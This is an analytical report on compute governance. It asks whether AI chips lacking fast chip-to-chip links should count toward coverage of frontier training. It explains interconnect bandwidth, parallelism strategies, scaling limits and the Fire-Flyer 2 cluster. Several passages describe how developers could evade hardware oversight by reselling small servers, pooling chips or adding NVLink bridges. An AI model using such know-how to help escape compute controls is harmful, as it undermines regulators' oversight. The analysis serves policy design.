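# Should AI chips without fast chip-to-chip links count as compute for frontier training?

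## What does it mean to count only cluster-capable chips?

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI through the hardware it runs on. Developers train advanced models on thousands of accelerators ("chips" in this report), which are processors specialised for AI's matrix arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. A few factories make these chips, mostly for large buyers, so governments can hope to track them in a way they cannot track code. Proposals range from reporting requirements for big data centres to international inspections.

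A natural measure of how much of the world's AI computing such a scheme reaches is the coverage share, which is the computing capacity under the rules divided by all the capacity that counts. Calculating the numerator requires an inventory, and calculating the denominator also requires deciding which processors count, because many processors can do some AI arithmetic, including many in gaming computers and in servers that render video.

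One proposal counts only chips that an owner could join into a large training cluster. It excludes chips without high-bandwidth links to one another, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and chips sold in small servers. Removing ungoverned chips from the denominator raises the coverage share, so excluding them needs a justification beyond convenience. The proposal also combines a property of the chip, whether it has fast links, with its location, whether it is in a large cluster. These should be treated separately.

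### Arithmetic, links and networks

Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an NVIDIA GPU announced in 2022. One H100-equivalent is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. NVIDIA also gives the H100 a rating of 1,979 trillion, but that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for matrices with many zeros. A Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's current flagship, is about four H100-equivalents. The L40S, a cheaper data-centre card that NVIDIA rates at 362 trillion, is 0.37.

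So eleven L40S cards count as much as one Rubin. That is fair for many jobs, but it may not be for training a large model, because the unit measures arithmetic and not how quickly the chips can pass data to each other.

Chips in a cluster pass data over two kinds of connection. A scale-up interconnect is a very fast link that lets a limited group of chips work almost as one. NVLink is the best-known example. A scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, is slower and joins servers into a cluster. *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (Tarraga-Moreno, Barley et al., 2025) describes the same division in terms of how systems are built, where scaling up packs more computation into each node and scaling out adds nodes. Here, a node is one server or rack whose chips share a scale-up interconnect or, where there is none, a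 common host computer.

Bandwidth drops sharply at the edge of the node. NVIDIA gives each GPU in its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 terabytes per second of networking outside the rack. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* documentation shows a wider gap, with 1,200 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per chip over ICI, Google's scale-up interconnect, and 12.5 GB/s (100 gigabits per second) over the data-centre network.

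Link speeds are easy to misread because makers tend to advertise the total of both directions, engineers often quote one direction, and network equipment is rated in gigabits, each an eighth of a gigabyte. Tarraga-Moreno and colleagues count eighteen NVLink connections on a GPU of the H100's generation, each carrying 200 gigabits per second one way, for a total of 3,600 gigabits per second, or 450 GB/s. NVIDIA advertises the same hardware as 900 GB/s, which counts both directions. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-way speed of 4 GB/s per lane for PCIe 5.0, the general-purpose slot inside a server, or 64 GB/s for sixteen lanes. NVLink is therefore about seven times as fast as PCIe 5.0, not fourteen times as dividing 900 by 64 would suggest.

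The table keeps the two figures apart. The one-way column is half the total.

| Chip or system | Link between chips | Total, both directions (GB/s per chip) | One way (GB/s per chip) | Chips that share the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L40S | PCIe 4.0 only | 64 | 32 | None; cards share a host |
| NVIDIA A100 | NVLink | 600 | 300 | 8 |
| NVIDIA H100 (SXM module) | NVLink | 900 | 450 | 8 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVLink | 3,000 | 1,500 | 72 |
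| Google TPU7x | ICI | 1,200 | 600 | Up to 9,216 |
| Google TPU 8t | ICI | 2,400 | 1,200 | Up to 9,600 |

NVIDIA's earlier, preliminary figure of 3,600 GB/s for Rubin still circulates. The TPU 8t speed comes from xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*, an analyst's page, and agrees with Google's statement that the chip doubles its predecessor's ICI bandwidth. A TPU divides its total bandwidth among its nearest neighbours in three dimensions, while NVIDIA's switches let a GPU use all of its bandwidth to reach any other GPU in the group, so equal totals would not mean equal bandwidth between two given chips.

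How much link bandwidth a chip needs depends on how much arithmetic it does. An H100 has fourteen times the link bandwidth of an L40S, but it also does nearly three times the arithmetic. Per H100-equivalent, the L40S has about 175 GB/s, the TPU7x a little over 500 and the H100 900. The L40S is still clearly the worst off, with about a fifth of the H100's bandwidth and a third of the TPU7x's, but the gaps are smaller than the raw link speeds suggest.

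### A test of function

NVLink belongs to NVIDIA, so "has NVLink" cannot be the test. That test would exclude every TPU, including those in pods of 9,216 chips on a single scale-up interconnect. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes an additional scale-out fabric that links more than 134,000 of Google's newer chips. Other makers are also linking their chips. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists Amazon's Trainium 3 servers and AMD's Helios racks among the rivals to NVIDIA's rack, and Huawei has its own interconnect for its Ascend chips.

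From here on, a cluster-capable chip means one that has a scale-up interconnect and that its owner can also join to many others over a scale-out network. A weakly linked chip has no scale-up interconnect, or has one much slower than those of its contemporaries. The L40S is weakly linked because it does not support NVLink, according to *NVIDIA L40S GPU Accelerator*, a listing by the reseller IT Creations. An owner can still connect a thousand L40S cards over Ethernet to form a large cluster of weakly linked chips, which is one reason to distinguish the chip from the cluster.

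The word "contemporaries" matters too, because link speeds have risen. The A100's 600 GB/s was excellent in 2020 and is a fifth of what a Rubin has now. A single cut-off for all chips that rose with the newest racks would eventually reclassify older chips as weak, even though their links would be as good as when people trained large models on them.

A product's form is also not enough to tell whether it is cluster-capable. NVIDIA offers a version of the H100 as a plug-in PCIe card with 600 GB/s of NVLink. The Cerebras CS-2 has 850,000 cores on one wafer of silicon, according to Duan and colleagues. Traffic that would cross between chips in other systems can stay on the wafer, so a regulator who looked only at external links would probably misjudge the CS-2.

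### Shavit's line

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) counts only chips with fast links between them. The paper proposes a way for governments to check that nobody is training a large model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model in their memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The scheme covers "ML chips", which Shavit defines as specialised accelerators with high bandwidth between them, such as the TPU, the A100, the H100 and AMD's MI250. It excludes consumer GPUs such as the RTX 4090, a gaming card with an inter-chip bandwidth of 64 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100.

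His main reason was that developers run nearly all large-scale training on data-centre accelerators, because dividing a model among many chips requires frequent transfers of large matrices. He added that the accelerators are generally more energy-efficient than consumer cards, and that licence terms often forbid companies to install consumer cards in data centres. He also argued on ethical grounds that enforcing rules on every GPU would mean surveillance of people's personal computers, which he considered highly unacceptable.

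These are good reasons for deciding whom to inspect, but weaker reasons for deciding what to count. If gaming cards could train a frontier model, a coverage share that omitted them would overstate how much compute the rules control, even if it was right not to inspect their owners. A licence term is also a weak reason to leave chips out of the count, because it restrains only those who intend to comply with it. Of Shavit's reasons, only the technical ones bear on the denominator, and bandwidth matters most among them.

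The L40S has the same 64 GB/s links as the gaming card, so Shavit's criterion excludes it. But it is a data-centre product, so no licence keeps it out of data centres and no privacy objection applies to counting it. Going by NVIDIA's maximum power ratings, it does roughly a quarter less arithmetic per watt than an H100, but a determined developer could pay for the extra electricity. If developers can work around the weak links, very little else in the argument would justify leaving such cards uncounted.

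Shavit allowed that the obstacle might be overcome. Work available to him in 2023 already suggested that large-scale training on consumer chips might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. If bad actors found such methods feasible, he wrote, regulators might instead need to find and monitor data centres directly, or regulate the high-capacity switches that fast networking between weakly linked chips could require. Another option was to retrofit consumer chips for monitoring.

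He also treated unmonitored hardware as a limit on his own scheme. Because a cheat could use older accelerators and less efficient chips, inspectors could be confident of detecting only training runs above a certain size. This position is more careful than saying that the excluded chips don't matter. Each one increases the size of the run a cheat could hide, though its poor links reduce how much it adds.

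His definition applies to a chip wherever it is located. An owner who splits a cluster among several data centres still falls within the framework, so long as the chips at each site are high-end.

### Fast chips in small servers

The case for excluding chips with fast links because their maker sold them a few at a time is much weaker than the case for excluding chips that lack fast links.

NVIDIA sells the SXM version of the H100, the module in the table above, in servers of four or eight. In that generation, NVLink normally connects only GPUs in the same server, up to eight. NVIDIA designed external switches that could extend it to 256 GPUs, but when it introduced the H100 architecture, it noted that this system was not yet available with H100 machines. The 256-GPU arrangement that Tarraga-Moreno and colleagues simulate uses a separate product, the GH200. Large customers therefore buy the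 same eight-GPU servers as small customers, but in large numbers.

A rule that excluded every eight-chip server would exclude the cluster Meta used to train Llama 3. According to Duan and colleagues, Meta trained the model on about 16,000 H100s for about 54 days. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,000 servers connected by a scale-out network.

A defender of the rule would say that it is meant to exclude standalone servers, such as a single machine in a university basement. One such machine is too slow to train a frontier model. Shavit estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take one H100 3,640 days, generously assuming that the chip always runs at full speed. At that rate, a server with eight H100s would need about fifteen months.

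But the server's owner can sell it, and the buyer can install it beside others and connect them. Shavit, who wants inspectors to be able to take these chips to a neutral site, mentions that they generally sit in easily removable servers. A reseller can remove them just as easily. A weakly linked chip such as the L40S, by contrast, stays weakly linked wherever it is installed, because it has no NVLink port and moving it can't add one.

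One of the training runs Shavit projects, at 1.27 × 10^26 operations, would occupy 4,030 H100s for a year at full speed. Somebody would have to gather about 500 eight-GPU servers to run it. Duan and colleagues report that Llama 3's training used only 38 to 41 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity, and at 40 per cent the requirement rises to about 1,260 servers. The buyer would also need switches, power and a building, and might well attract notice. This argument depends on what the hardware permits, not on a recorded case of anyone doing it. Small servers therefore belong in an estimate of the capacity that exists, though someone estimating who could begin a frontier run tomorrow would be right to exclude them.

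Owners can also pool chips without selling them. Shavit considers several owners who each lend a small part of their stock to a shared training run, so that no single contribution looks large. He proposes monitoring them all as if they were one owner with access to all the world's chips, but concedes that this would take far more inspections and would probably work only for the largest runs.

The size of the box is an even poorer guide for current products. NVIDIA sells Rubin GPUs in racks of 72 and also in a four-GPU unit, the NVL4, which it markets for scientific computing. Google also puts four TPUs on each host, but ICI connects the hosts across the entire pod. Knowing that a host has four chips therefore reveals almost nothing about how many chips can train together at full speed.

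An exemption for small nodes would be easier to defend if the hardware itself kept them small. In a footnote about chips for education and small-scale research, Shavit raises the possibility that a maker could restrict which connections the chips can form, so that nobody could use them in large-scale training. He leaves open how an inspector could later confirm an owner's actual wiring.

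## Why does training a large model need fast links between chips?

Shavit argues that dividing a model among chips means frequently moving large matrices between them. This is true of some ways of dividing it and much less true of others, so a developer with slow links has some choice in how to divide the model.

Training repeats one step many times. In the forward pass, the chips take a batch of text, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and pass each token through the model's layers to produce a prediction. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse to calculate gradients, which measure how a change in each of the model's weights would affect the predictions. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the weights, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights.

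### Why one chip isn't enough

NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the memory needed to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. The weights take about 810 GB, the gradients 1,620 GB, and the optimizer's running records for each weight 4,860 GB. Activations, the intermediate results that the chips keep for the backward pass, take another 5,575 GB for a sequence of 8,000 tokens. The total of about 12,865 GB would fill 161 H100s with 80 GB each, or 268 L40S cards with 48 GB each.

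Developers can reduce the memory needed by discarding most activations and recalculating them later, which takes extra arithmetic. They can also spread the optimizer's records over the whole cluster, so that each replica (one full copy of the model, held by one chip or a group) stores only part of them. But the weights alone would still fill 11 H100s or 17 L40S cards. A developer using L40S cards therefore has to divide the model among more chips, and the links between those chips are slower.

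More memory can partly make up for a slow network. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 H100s with 32 H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed per chip but more memory (141 GB each). Both clusters used eight-GPU nodes joined by InfiniBand at only 100 gigabits per second. The H100 cluster, with twice the total arithmetic speed, was generally faster. But the H200 cluster was faster in the jobs with the most communication, provided that the researchers carefully tuned how they divided the model among the chips.

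### Tensor parallelism

Developers divide training across chips in four main ways and usually combine several of them. One of these, tensor parallelism, splits the weight matrices inside each layer. Every chip multiplies the same tokens by its own slice of the weights and gets a partial sum. The chips must then add up their partial sums and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce, before any chip can start the next multiplication.

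*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives the minimum traffic for an all-reduce. For each number in the result, each of N chips must receive 2(N − 1)/N numbers, which approaches two as N grows. Switches that do the addition can roughly halve this. An ordinary layer has an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, making four per layer for every token.

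Whether that is a lot depends on how much arithmetic the chips do in between. Suppose a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, represents each token with h numbers, where h is the model's width. A layer then has about 12h² weights. Each weight requires two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the layer requires 72h² operations per token. If eight chips share the layer, each does 9h². The timing formulas in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) give the same figure, apart from a term for comparing tokens with each other, which would add about 8 per cent here for a sequence of 8,192 tokens.

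In each of the four all-reduces, a chip sends 2 × 7/8 = 1.75 numbers per value. This adds up to 7h numbers per token, or 14h bytes at two bytes per number.

Llama 3's largest version has a width of 16,384 and 126 layers. As a check on the first formula, 126 × 12h² comes to 406 billion weights, which is very close to the real number. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its rated speed, about what Meta achieved, does 400 trillion operations per second. It needs 6.0 microseconds for its share of one layer's work on one token, and it has to send 229,376 bytes. The time for that depends on the link:

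| Link | One way (GB/s) | Sending time (microseconds) | Share of time spent computing, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 | 450 | 0.5 | 92% |
| NVLink, H800 | 200 | 1.1 | 84% |
| PCIe 5.0 | 64 | 3.6 | 63% |
| InfiniBand, 400 gigabits per second | 50 | 4.6 | 57% |
| PCIe 4.0 | 32 | 7.2 | 46% |

The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower NVLink that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. In this example, it loses little time to its slower links, but a chip as fast as an H100 connected over PCIe 4.0 would spend more than half its time waiting.

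The calculation ignores overlap, where a chip sends some data while it calculates something else. Overlap would help the slow links most, but it is hard to arrange here because the next multiplication needs the sum that the chips are still computing. Even when communication overlaps with computing, it can lengthen a training step. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Echo*, trained small models on eight A100s and found that steps with overlap took up to 1.48 times as long as they would have with no communication, possibly because the two compete for the chip's memory.

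Two other simplifications in the example make slow links look better than they are. Meta's 40 per cent already includes time lost to communication, so an H100 that is actually calculating runs faster than the example assumes. The example also uses advertised link speeds, which real links don't reach. *FlashBoot* (2026) measured about 825 GB/s on NVLink rated at 900 GB/s one way, but that was for a single copy between GPUs, which is close to the best case. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) finds that message size, the number of chips taking part and the need to synchronize all reduce effective bandwidth below the theoretical limit. Cards in the same server may also compete for a shared PCIe path, because PCIe connects devices in a tree with a single root, as Duan and colleagues describe.

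The example also makes the L40S look worse than it is, because it pairs the L40S's link with the much faster arithmetic of an H100. At 40 per cent of its own rated speed, an L40S would need 16.7 microseconds for the arithmetic and 7.2 for sending the data, so it would spend 70 per cent of its time computing. That is a real loss compared with the H100's 92 per cent, but hardly prohibitive.

Arithmetic grows with the square of the model's width, while traffic grows only in proportion to the width, so doubling the width halves the ratio of sending time to computing time. At a width of 8,192, sending the data over PCIe 4.0 would take 3.6 microseconds and computing on an H100 would take 1.5. At 32,768, sending would take 14.3 microseconds and computing 24.2. Larger batches don't change the ratio at a given width, because each extra token adds arithmetic and traffic in the same proportion.

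Splitting a layer among more chips leaves each chip with less arithmetic relative to the data it sends. With 64 chips instead of eight, each does an eighth as much arithmetic, which takes about 0.75 microseconds, but sends slightly more data. Sending that data would take 0.57 microseconds even at the H100's NVLink speed. Developers therefore usually limit tensor parallelism to the chips that share a scale-up interconnect, as Go and colleagues did in all their experiments.

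### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. For each token, a stage only has to send h activations forward to the next stage and h gradients back to the previous one.

If a stage of the model above has 16 layers and eight H100s, computing takes about 97 microseconds per token. Sending the boundary data in both directions takes 1.3 microseconds at 50 GB/s, even if a single chip sends all of it. So either an ordinary scale-out network or PCIe would be fast enough.

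The drawback is that chips sit idle, because later stages can't start until earlier ones have finished. To reduce the idle time, developers cut the batch into microbatches and feed them through one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share under a simple schedule is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). Eight stages would sit idle 47 per cent of the time with eight microbatches, and 11 per cent with 56. A newer schedule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe removes the idle time altogether, but needs about twice the memory of a standard alternative. Extra memory is easy to find in a large cluster, but needing it might be a problem for chips already short of it.

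### Data parallelism

Data parallelism gives each replica of the model a different part of the batch. The replicas compute their gradients separately, average them in an all-reduce and update their weights identically. Each replica sends about two numbers per weight per step. That is a lot of data, but the chips do a whole step's arithmetic for each exchange.

Suppose that 128 replicas of the 405-billion-weight model, each on 128 H100s, share a batch of 16 million tokens. Each chip spends about 5.9 seconds computing a step. Its gradient traffic is 12.7 GB, which takes 0.25 seconds to send at 50 GB/s and one second at 100 gigabits per second. The chip can send the gradients for some layers while still computing others.

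*RATrain* (2026) reports how this works on a supercomputer with limited bandwidth, built from Chinese MT-3000 processors. As the number of compute clusters in use rose from 256 to 1,024, the time per training step for a 7-billion-weight model rose only from 144.3 to 148.8 seconds, an efficiency of 97 per cent. But the batch grew in proportion to the number of clusters, from about 4 million tokens to about 17 million, which is very large for such a small model. The test therefore shows that the machine can process more text per second, but not that the model learns proportionally faster.

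Extra tokens in a batch add little beyond the critical batch size, because the gradients are already precise enough. So developers can make up for slow links only to a point by giving each replica more work between exchanges. A later section covers another approach, which is to exchange gradients less often.

Plain data parallelism requires each replica to hold the whole model, so a developer whose chips are too small for that has to divide each replica. Fully sharded data parallelism avoids tensor parallelism by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip. The chip receives the other weights from other chips one layer at a time and discards them after use. It has to receive every layer twice per step and then distribute the gradients, so its traffic per step is about three numbers for every weight in the model.

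For 405 billion weights, that comes to 2.4 terabytes per chip per step, or 49 seconds at 50 GB/s. An H100 would have to process about 8,000 tokens in each step for computing to take as long as the transfers. A batch of 16 million tokens is enough for about 2,000 chips to each process that many. A developer with 16,000 chips would need a batch of nearly 130 million tokens, probably far beyond the point where larger batches help. This method can still work over slow links, but they limit how many chips a developer can use efficiently at once.

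### Expert parallelism

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have many more weights without much more arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts and the results must be sent back. If a chip starts with T tokens, sends each to K experts and belongs to a group of E chips, it sends out about T × K × h × (E − 1)/E numbers by NVIDIA's formula, where h is the count of numbers that represent each token. Returning the results doubles the total, and the backward pass doubles it again.

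DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and sends each token to eight routed experts. In a group of 64 chips, with two bytes per number, a chip would send about 450,000 bytes per token per layer. An H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second would take about 9 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token in one layer. Sending the data would take 1 microsecond at 450 GB/s and 9 microseconds at 50 GB/s, as long as the arithmetic. This is roughly in line with NVIDIA's report that, without optimization, this traffic can take up to 60 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training time when the experts span several nodes.

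In a dense model, more weights mean more arithmetic, so communication takes a smaller share of training time as the model grows. This doesn't happen in a mixture of experts, where adding experts fills memory and spreads the model over more chips, but the arithmetic per token stays about the same. NVIDIA calls this kind of training fundamentally communication-bound unless developers split the model across chips in a way that addresses the problem.

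An eight-chip node is often too small to hold all of a model's experts, which helps explain the move to racks of 72 GPUs. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) reports that NVIDIA plans groups of 1,152 GPUs and that Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 accelerators. *LatentMoE* (2026) assumes a group of 64 GPUs for its experts, so that their traffic stays within one NVIDIA rack.

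Developers can still train such models on smaller nodes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster of eight-GPU nodes, where groups of more than eight GPUs have to communicate over InfiniBand. But each B300 GPU there has an 800-gigabit network connection (100 GB/s one way), which is faster than a PCIe 5.0 slot. A card without NVLink has to send all its traffic through its slot, so it couldn't make full use of that network.

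### What happens when only the link changes

Comparing hardware generations is a poor way to measure the value of links between chips. NVIDIA reports 1,048 trillion operations per second per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 on its GB200 racks, against 368 trillion on H100s. The GB200 system connects many more GPUs over NVLink, but each GPU is also much faster, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the gain comes from the links.

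*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) offers a better comparison because the GPUs and the job stayed the same. NVIDIA's developers found that their software could spread expert groups across several GB200 racks without warning, which pushed the traffic onto InfiniBand. When they confined each group to one rack, overall throughput rose by 20 per cent. The job was reinforcement learning, which combines training with generating text, so the gain for ordinary training could be larger or smaller.

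Raffi and colleagues measured communication time on a wider range of machines. Their benchmark sends the messages that real training would send but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses, calculated from each chip's rated speed. In a single server with eight A100s, communication took less than about 10 per cent of the time. In a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs, it took between 41 and 58 per cent in some configurations. On four supercomputers, it took from about 30 per cent to more than 60–80 per cent once the job spread across even a few nodes.

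The rack did worse than the older server even though each of its GPUs has three times the NVLink bandwidth of an A100. The newer chips finish their arithmetic so quickly that there is less time for communication to overlap with it.

These percentages are probably too high for real training. When the researchers ran one of the jobs in PyTorch, a standard training framework, it took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark, because real software does a lot of work that the pauses leave out. The training method mattered as much as the machine. Plain data parallelism did worst, often spending over 70 per cent of its time on communication at larger scales, but the test used a small image model with little arithmetic between exchanges. Fully sharded data parallelism was tested on models of 7 and 8 billion weights, with each group of eight GPUs splitting a model's weights between them. It stayed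 below 10 per cent throughout, so the slow network between nodes barely held back training at that size.

The benefit of fast links also depends on the number of chips. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) varies the number of GPUs that share NVLink while training a 480-billion-weight model, presumably in simulation given the scale. With 8,000 GPUs, larger groups made little difference. With 32,000, utilization per GPU was 87 per cent in groups of 32 and 68 per cent in groups of eight. The batch stayed at 16 million tokens, so with more GPUs, each did less arithmetic per step and communication took up a larger share of the time.

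An older model gives a much larger effect. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer-scale Computing*, estimated that raising NVLink's bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 2 terabytes per second, counting both directions, would cut the time to train GPT-3 on 16,384 H100s by 36.9 per cent. A saving that large requires NVLink traffic to have taken about two-thirds of the original training time, compared with 8 per cent in the eight-way example above. The most likely explanation is that their model, which assumed nodes of 256 GPUs, split layers among far more than eight chips. Their result is evidence about very wide splits, but it is weak evidence of how much a faster NVLink would speed up training on ordinary eight-GPU nodes.

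### Limits on the size of a run

Slow links become more of a problem as training runs grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this theoretically, since testing it directly would take millions of GPUs. They asked how large a three-month run could be before data movement pushed utilization below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. Their simulator tries every way of combining the four kinds of parallelism and picks the fastest.

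For dense models trained on eight-GPU H100 nodes joined by InfiniBand, the estimated limit for a three-month run is about 2 × 10^28 operations, roughly two hundred times the largest run at the time. The estimate for A100 nodes is similar, at 3 × 10^28, because the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than network speed. If NVLink could join any number of H100s, the limit would rise to 4 × 10^29. Beyond that, faster links stop helping because of latency, the fixed delay in every message and every multiplication. At around 10^31 operations, these delays alone would take up the full three months.

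Bandwidth matters because each chip needs a large enough piece of every weight matrix to keep it busy while it exchanges results. In the paper's formula, the smallest efficient piece is a square with sides of 4C/(3B), where C is the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip does per second and B is how many numbers it can receive per second. Halving the bandwidth doubles the side length. In the paper's simplified equations, the size of the largest efficient training run is inversely proportional to the fourth power of that length, so halving the bandwidth cuts it to one-sixteenth.

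The same equations give a rough estimate of how much losing NVLink would shrink the largest efficient training run. They treat each eight-GPU node as one big chip. Without NVLink, the unit is a single GPU with an eighth of the node's arithmetic speed and network bandwidth. The smallest efficient piece stays the same size, but the largest efficient run scales with the square of the unit's speed, so it falls to a sixty-fourth. For H100s with 50 GB/s each, that is about 3 × 10^26 operations, enough to occupy about 38,000 of them for three months at full speed.

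That is still more than twice the run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations that Shavit projected, and larger than any run Erdil and Schneider-Joseph knew of in 2024. If the estimate is roughly right, weak links would not have stopped a developer with enough chips from matching the frontier at that time, but they would have seriously hampered a run ten or a hundred times larger.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The model leaves out hardware failures and assumes ideal scheduling, which makes it optimistic. Its results also depend heavily on the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch grows slowly as runs get larger, roughly with the sixth root of total operations. Under a faster rule that DeepSeek's researchers proposed, the limit for H100 nodes rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33, if latency still allows it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph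 consider that rather optimistic.

Beyond the limit, adding chips still speeds up training until latency becomes the main constraint, but each added chip contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilization typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips would do about four times as much work, so a developer who could get weakly linked chips cheaply enough might accept the lower utilization.

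## How well can large models be trained on chips with weak links or none?

Engineers at High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and DeepSeek, the AI company that grew out of it, built the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster with 10,000 A100 GPUs on PCIe cards, eight to a server. They accepted lower performance per chip in return for cheaper hardware. They chose the cards in 2021, mainly for models with fewer than a billion weights, such as image classifiers.

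### What Fire-Flyer 2's 80 per cent measures

NVIDIA's DGX-A100 server connects its eight A100 GPUs over NVLink and has nine 200-gigabit InfiniBand adapters. A Fire-Flyer server had no NVLink at first, and its eight GPUs shared one adapter, which left each with about 3 GB/s one way. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) nevertheless report in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* 80 per cent of the DGX-A100's performance for about half the construction cost (11,600 units in their relative prices, against 23,000 for a DGX cluster of the same size). Nearly a third of the saving came from the network, which needed 122 switches instead of 1,320.

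The 80 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much weak links slow training. The direct comparison behind it is a benchmark of matrix multiplication, which a single GPU can do without any links. The PCIe cards reached 83 per cent of the speed of the GPUs in a DGX (220 trillion 16-bit operations per second against 263 trillion). An and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the PCIe card and the SXM module, and they don't compare the two systems on the same language model.

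Their timings do allow a rough check. They trained LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, on batches of 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At six operations per weight per token, a step takes about 6.5 × 10^17 operations. With 64 GPUs, the step took 64.1 seconds, which works out at 51 per cent of the A100's rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. With 512 GPUs, it took 9.7 seconds, or 42 per cent. (The paper gives the efficiency of going from 64 GPUs to 512 as 91 per cent, but these step times give 82.)

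For comparison, *Democratizing AI* (2025) lists utilization of 52 per cent for a trillion-weight model on 3,072 A100s and 55 per cent for a 175-billion-weight model on 12,288, both on servers with full NVLink. So 80 per cent may be about right for a small language model on a few hundred GPUs. But the NVLink systems maintained their utilization with far larger models and many more GPUs, and there is no comparable figure for Fire-Flyer 2 at that scale.

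### Software in place of links

HFReduce, the team's software for averaging gradients, does the averaging on the host computer instead of the GPUs. Each GPU copies its gradients into the host's memory in chunks. The CPU adds them up across all eight GPUs, exchanges the sum with other nodes over InfiniBand and copies the result back. Each number crosses a GPU's PCIe slot once in each direction. NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library, passes the data around the GPUs in a ring, which needs nearly twice the PCIe bandwidth. NCCL also occupies the GPU's computing units, whereas HFReduce uses a separate copying engine, so the GPU can keep calculating.

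In tests on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between nodes, while NCCL moved only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s. NCCL was slower partly because the servers' AMD processors lack a feature that speeds up transfers between GPUs and network adapters, so HFReduce's advantage might be smaller on other hosts. Host memory also limits HFReduce. Each gigabyte of gradients causes about 24 gigabytes of memory traffic, which would cap its speed at 13.3 GB/s even without other bottlenecks.

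HaiScale, the team's training framework, assigns each of the eight GPUs in a server to a different replica of the model, so that they pass activations to the next pipeline stage at different times and don't all need the shared network adapter at once. Because GPUs in the same server work on different replicas, they don't split layers between them, which removes the traffic that most needs fast links.

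This worked well until each GPU had too little computation to do between exchanges. With the batch size held fixed, DeepSeekMoE-16B, a small mixture-of-experts model, trained 93 per cent as efficiently on 320 GPUs as on 40, and 76 per cent as efficiently on 640.

As its demand for language models grew, the team added NVLink bridges, which join two PCIe cards at 600 GB/s, to make tensor parallelism practical within each pair. The bridges also raised HFReduce's speed above 10 GB/s. An and colleagues say they had left the bridges out at first to save money and keep the system stable. The worry about stability was reasonable, since NVLink errors later made up 43 per cent of the GPU errors they logged in a year. Their claim that the cluster met the needs of early language models refers to the version with bridges.

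For anyone counting chips, the bridges matter more than the 80 per cent figure, because an owner used them to improve the links between installed chips without replacing any. The PCIe A100 has an NVLink port, unlike the L40S. A rule that excluded all PCIe cards would have left out 10,000 A100s, or about 3,200 H100-equivalents, that DeepSeek went on to use for its language models.

According to An and colleagues, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, also moved towards faster links, switching from PCIe GPUs to servers like the DGX to train large language models. An and colleagues plan to give every GPU in their next PCIe server its own network adapter, because mixture-of-experts models send so much data between nodes.

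### DeepSeek-V3 and the slower NVLink

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the export version of the H100. The H800 does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its NVLink runs at 400 GB/s instead of 900 (counting both directions). Each GPU had its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapter, giving it sixteen times the network bandwidth of a GPU in Fire-Flyer 2.

The DeepSeek-V3 team divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over groups of 64 GPUs, each across eight nodes. It used no tensor parallelism, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attributes to limited NVLink bandwidth. Without tensor parallelism, the team had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some activations in the backward pass.

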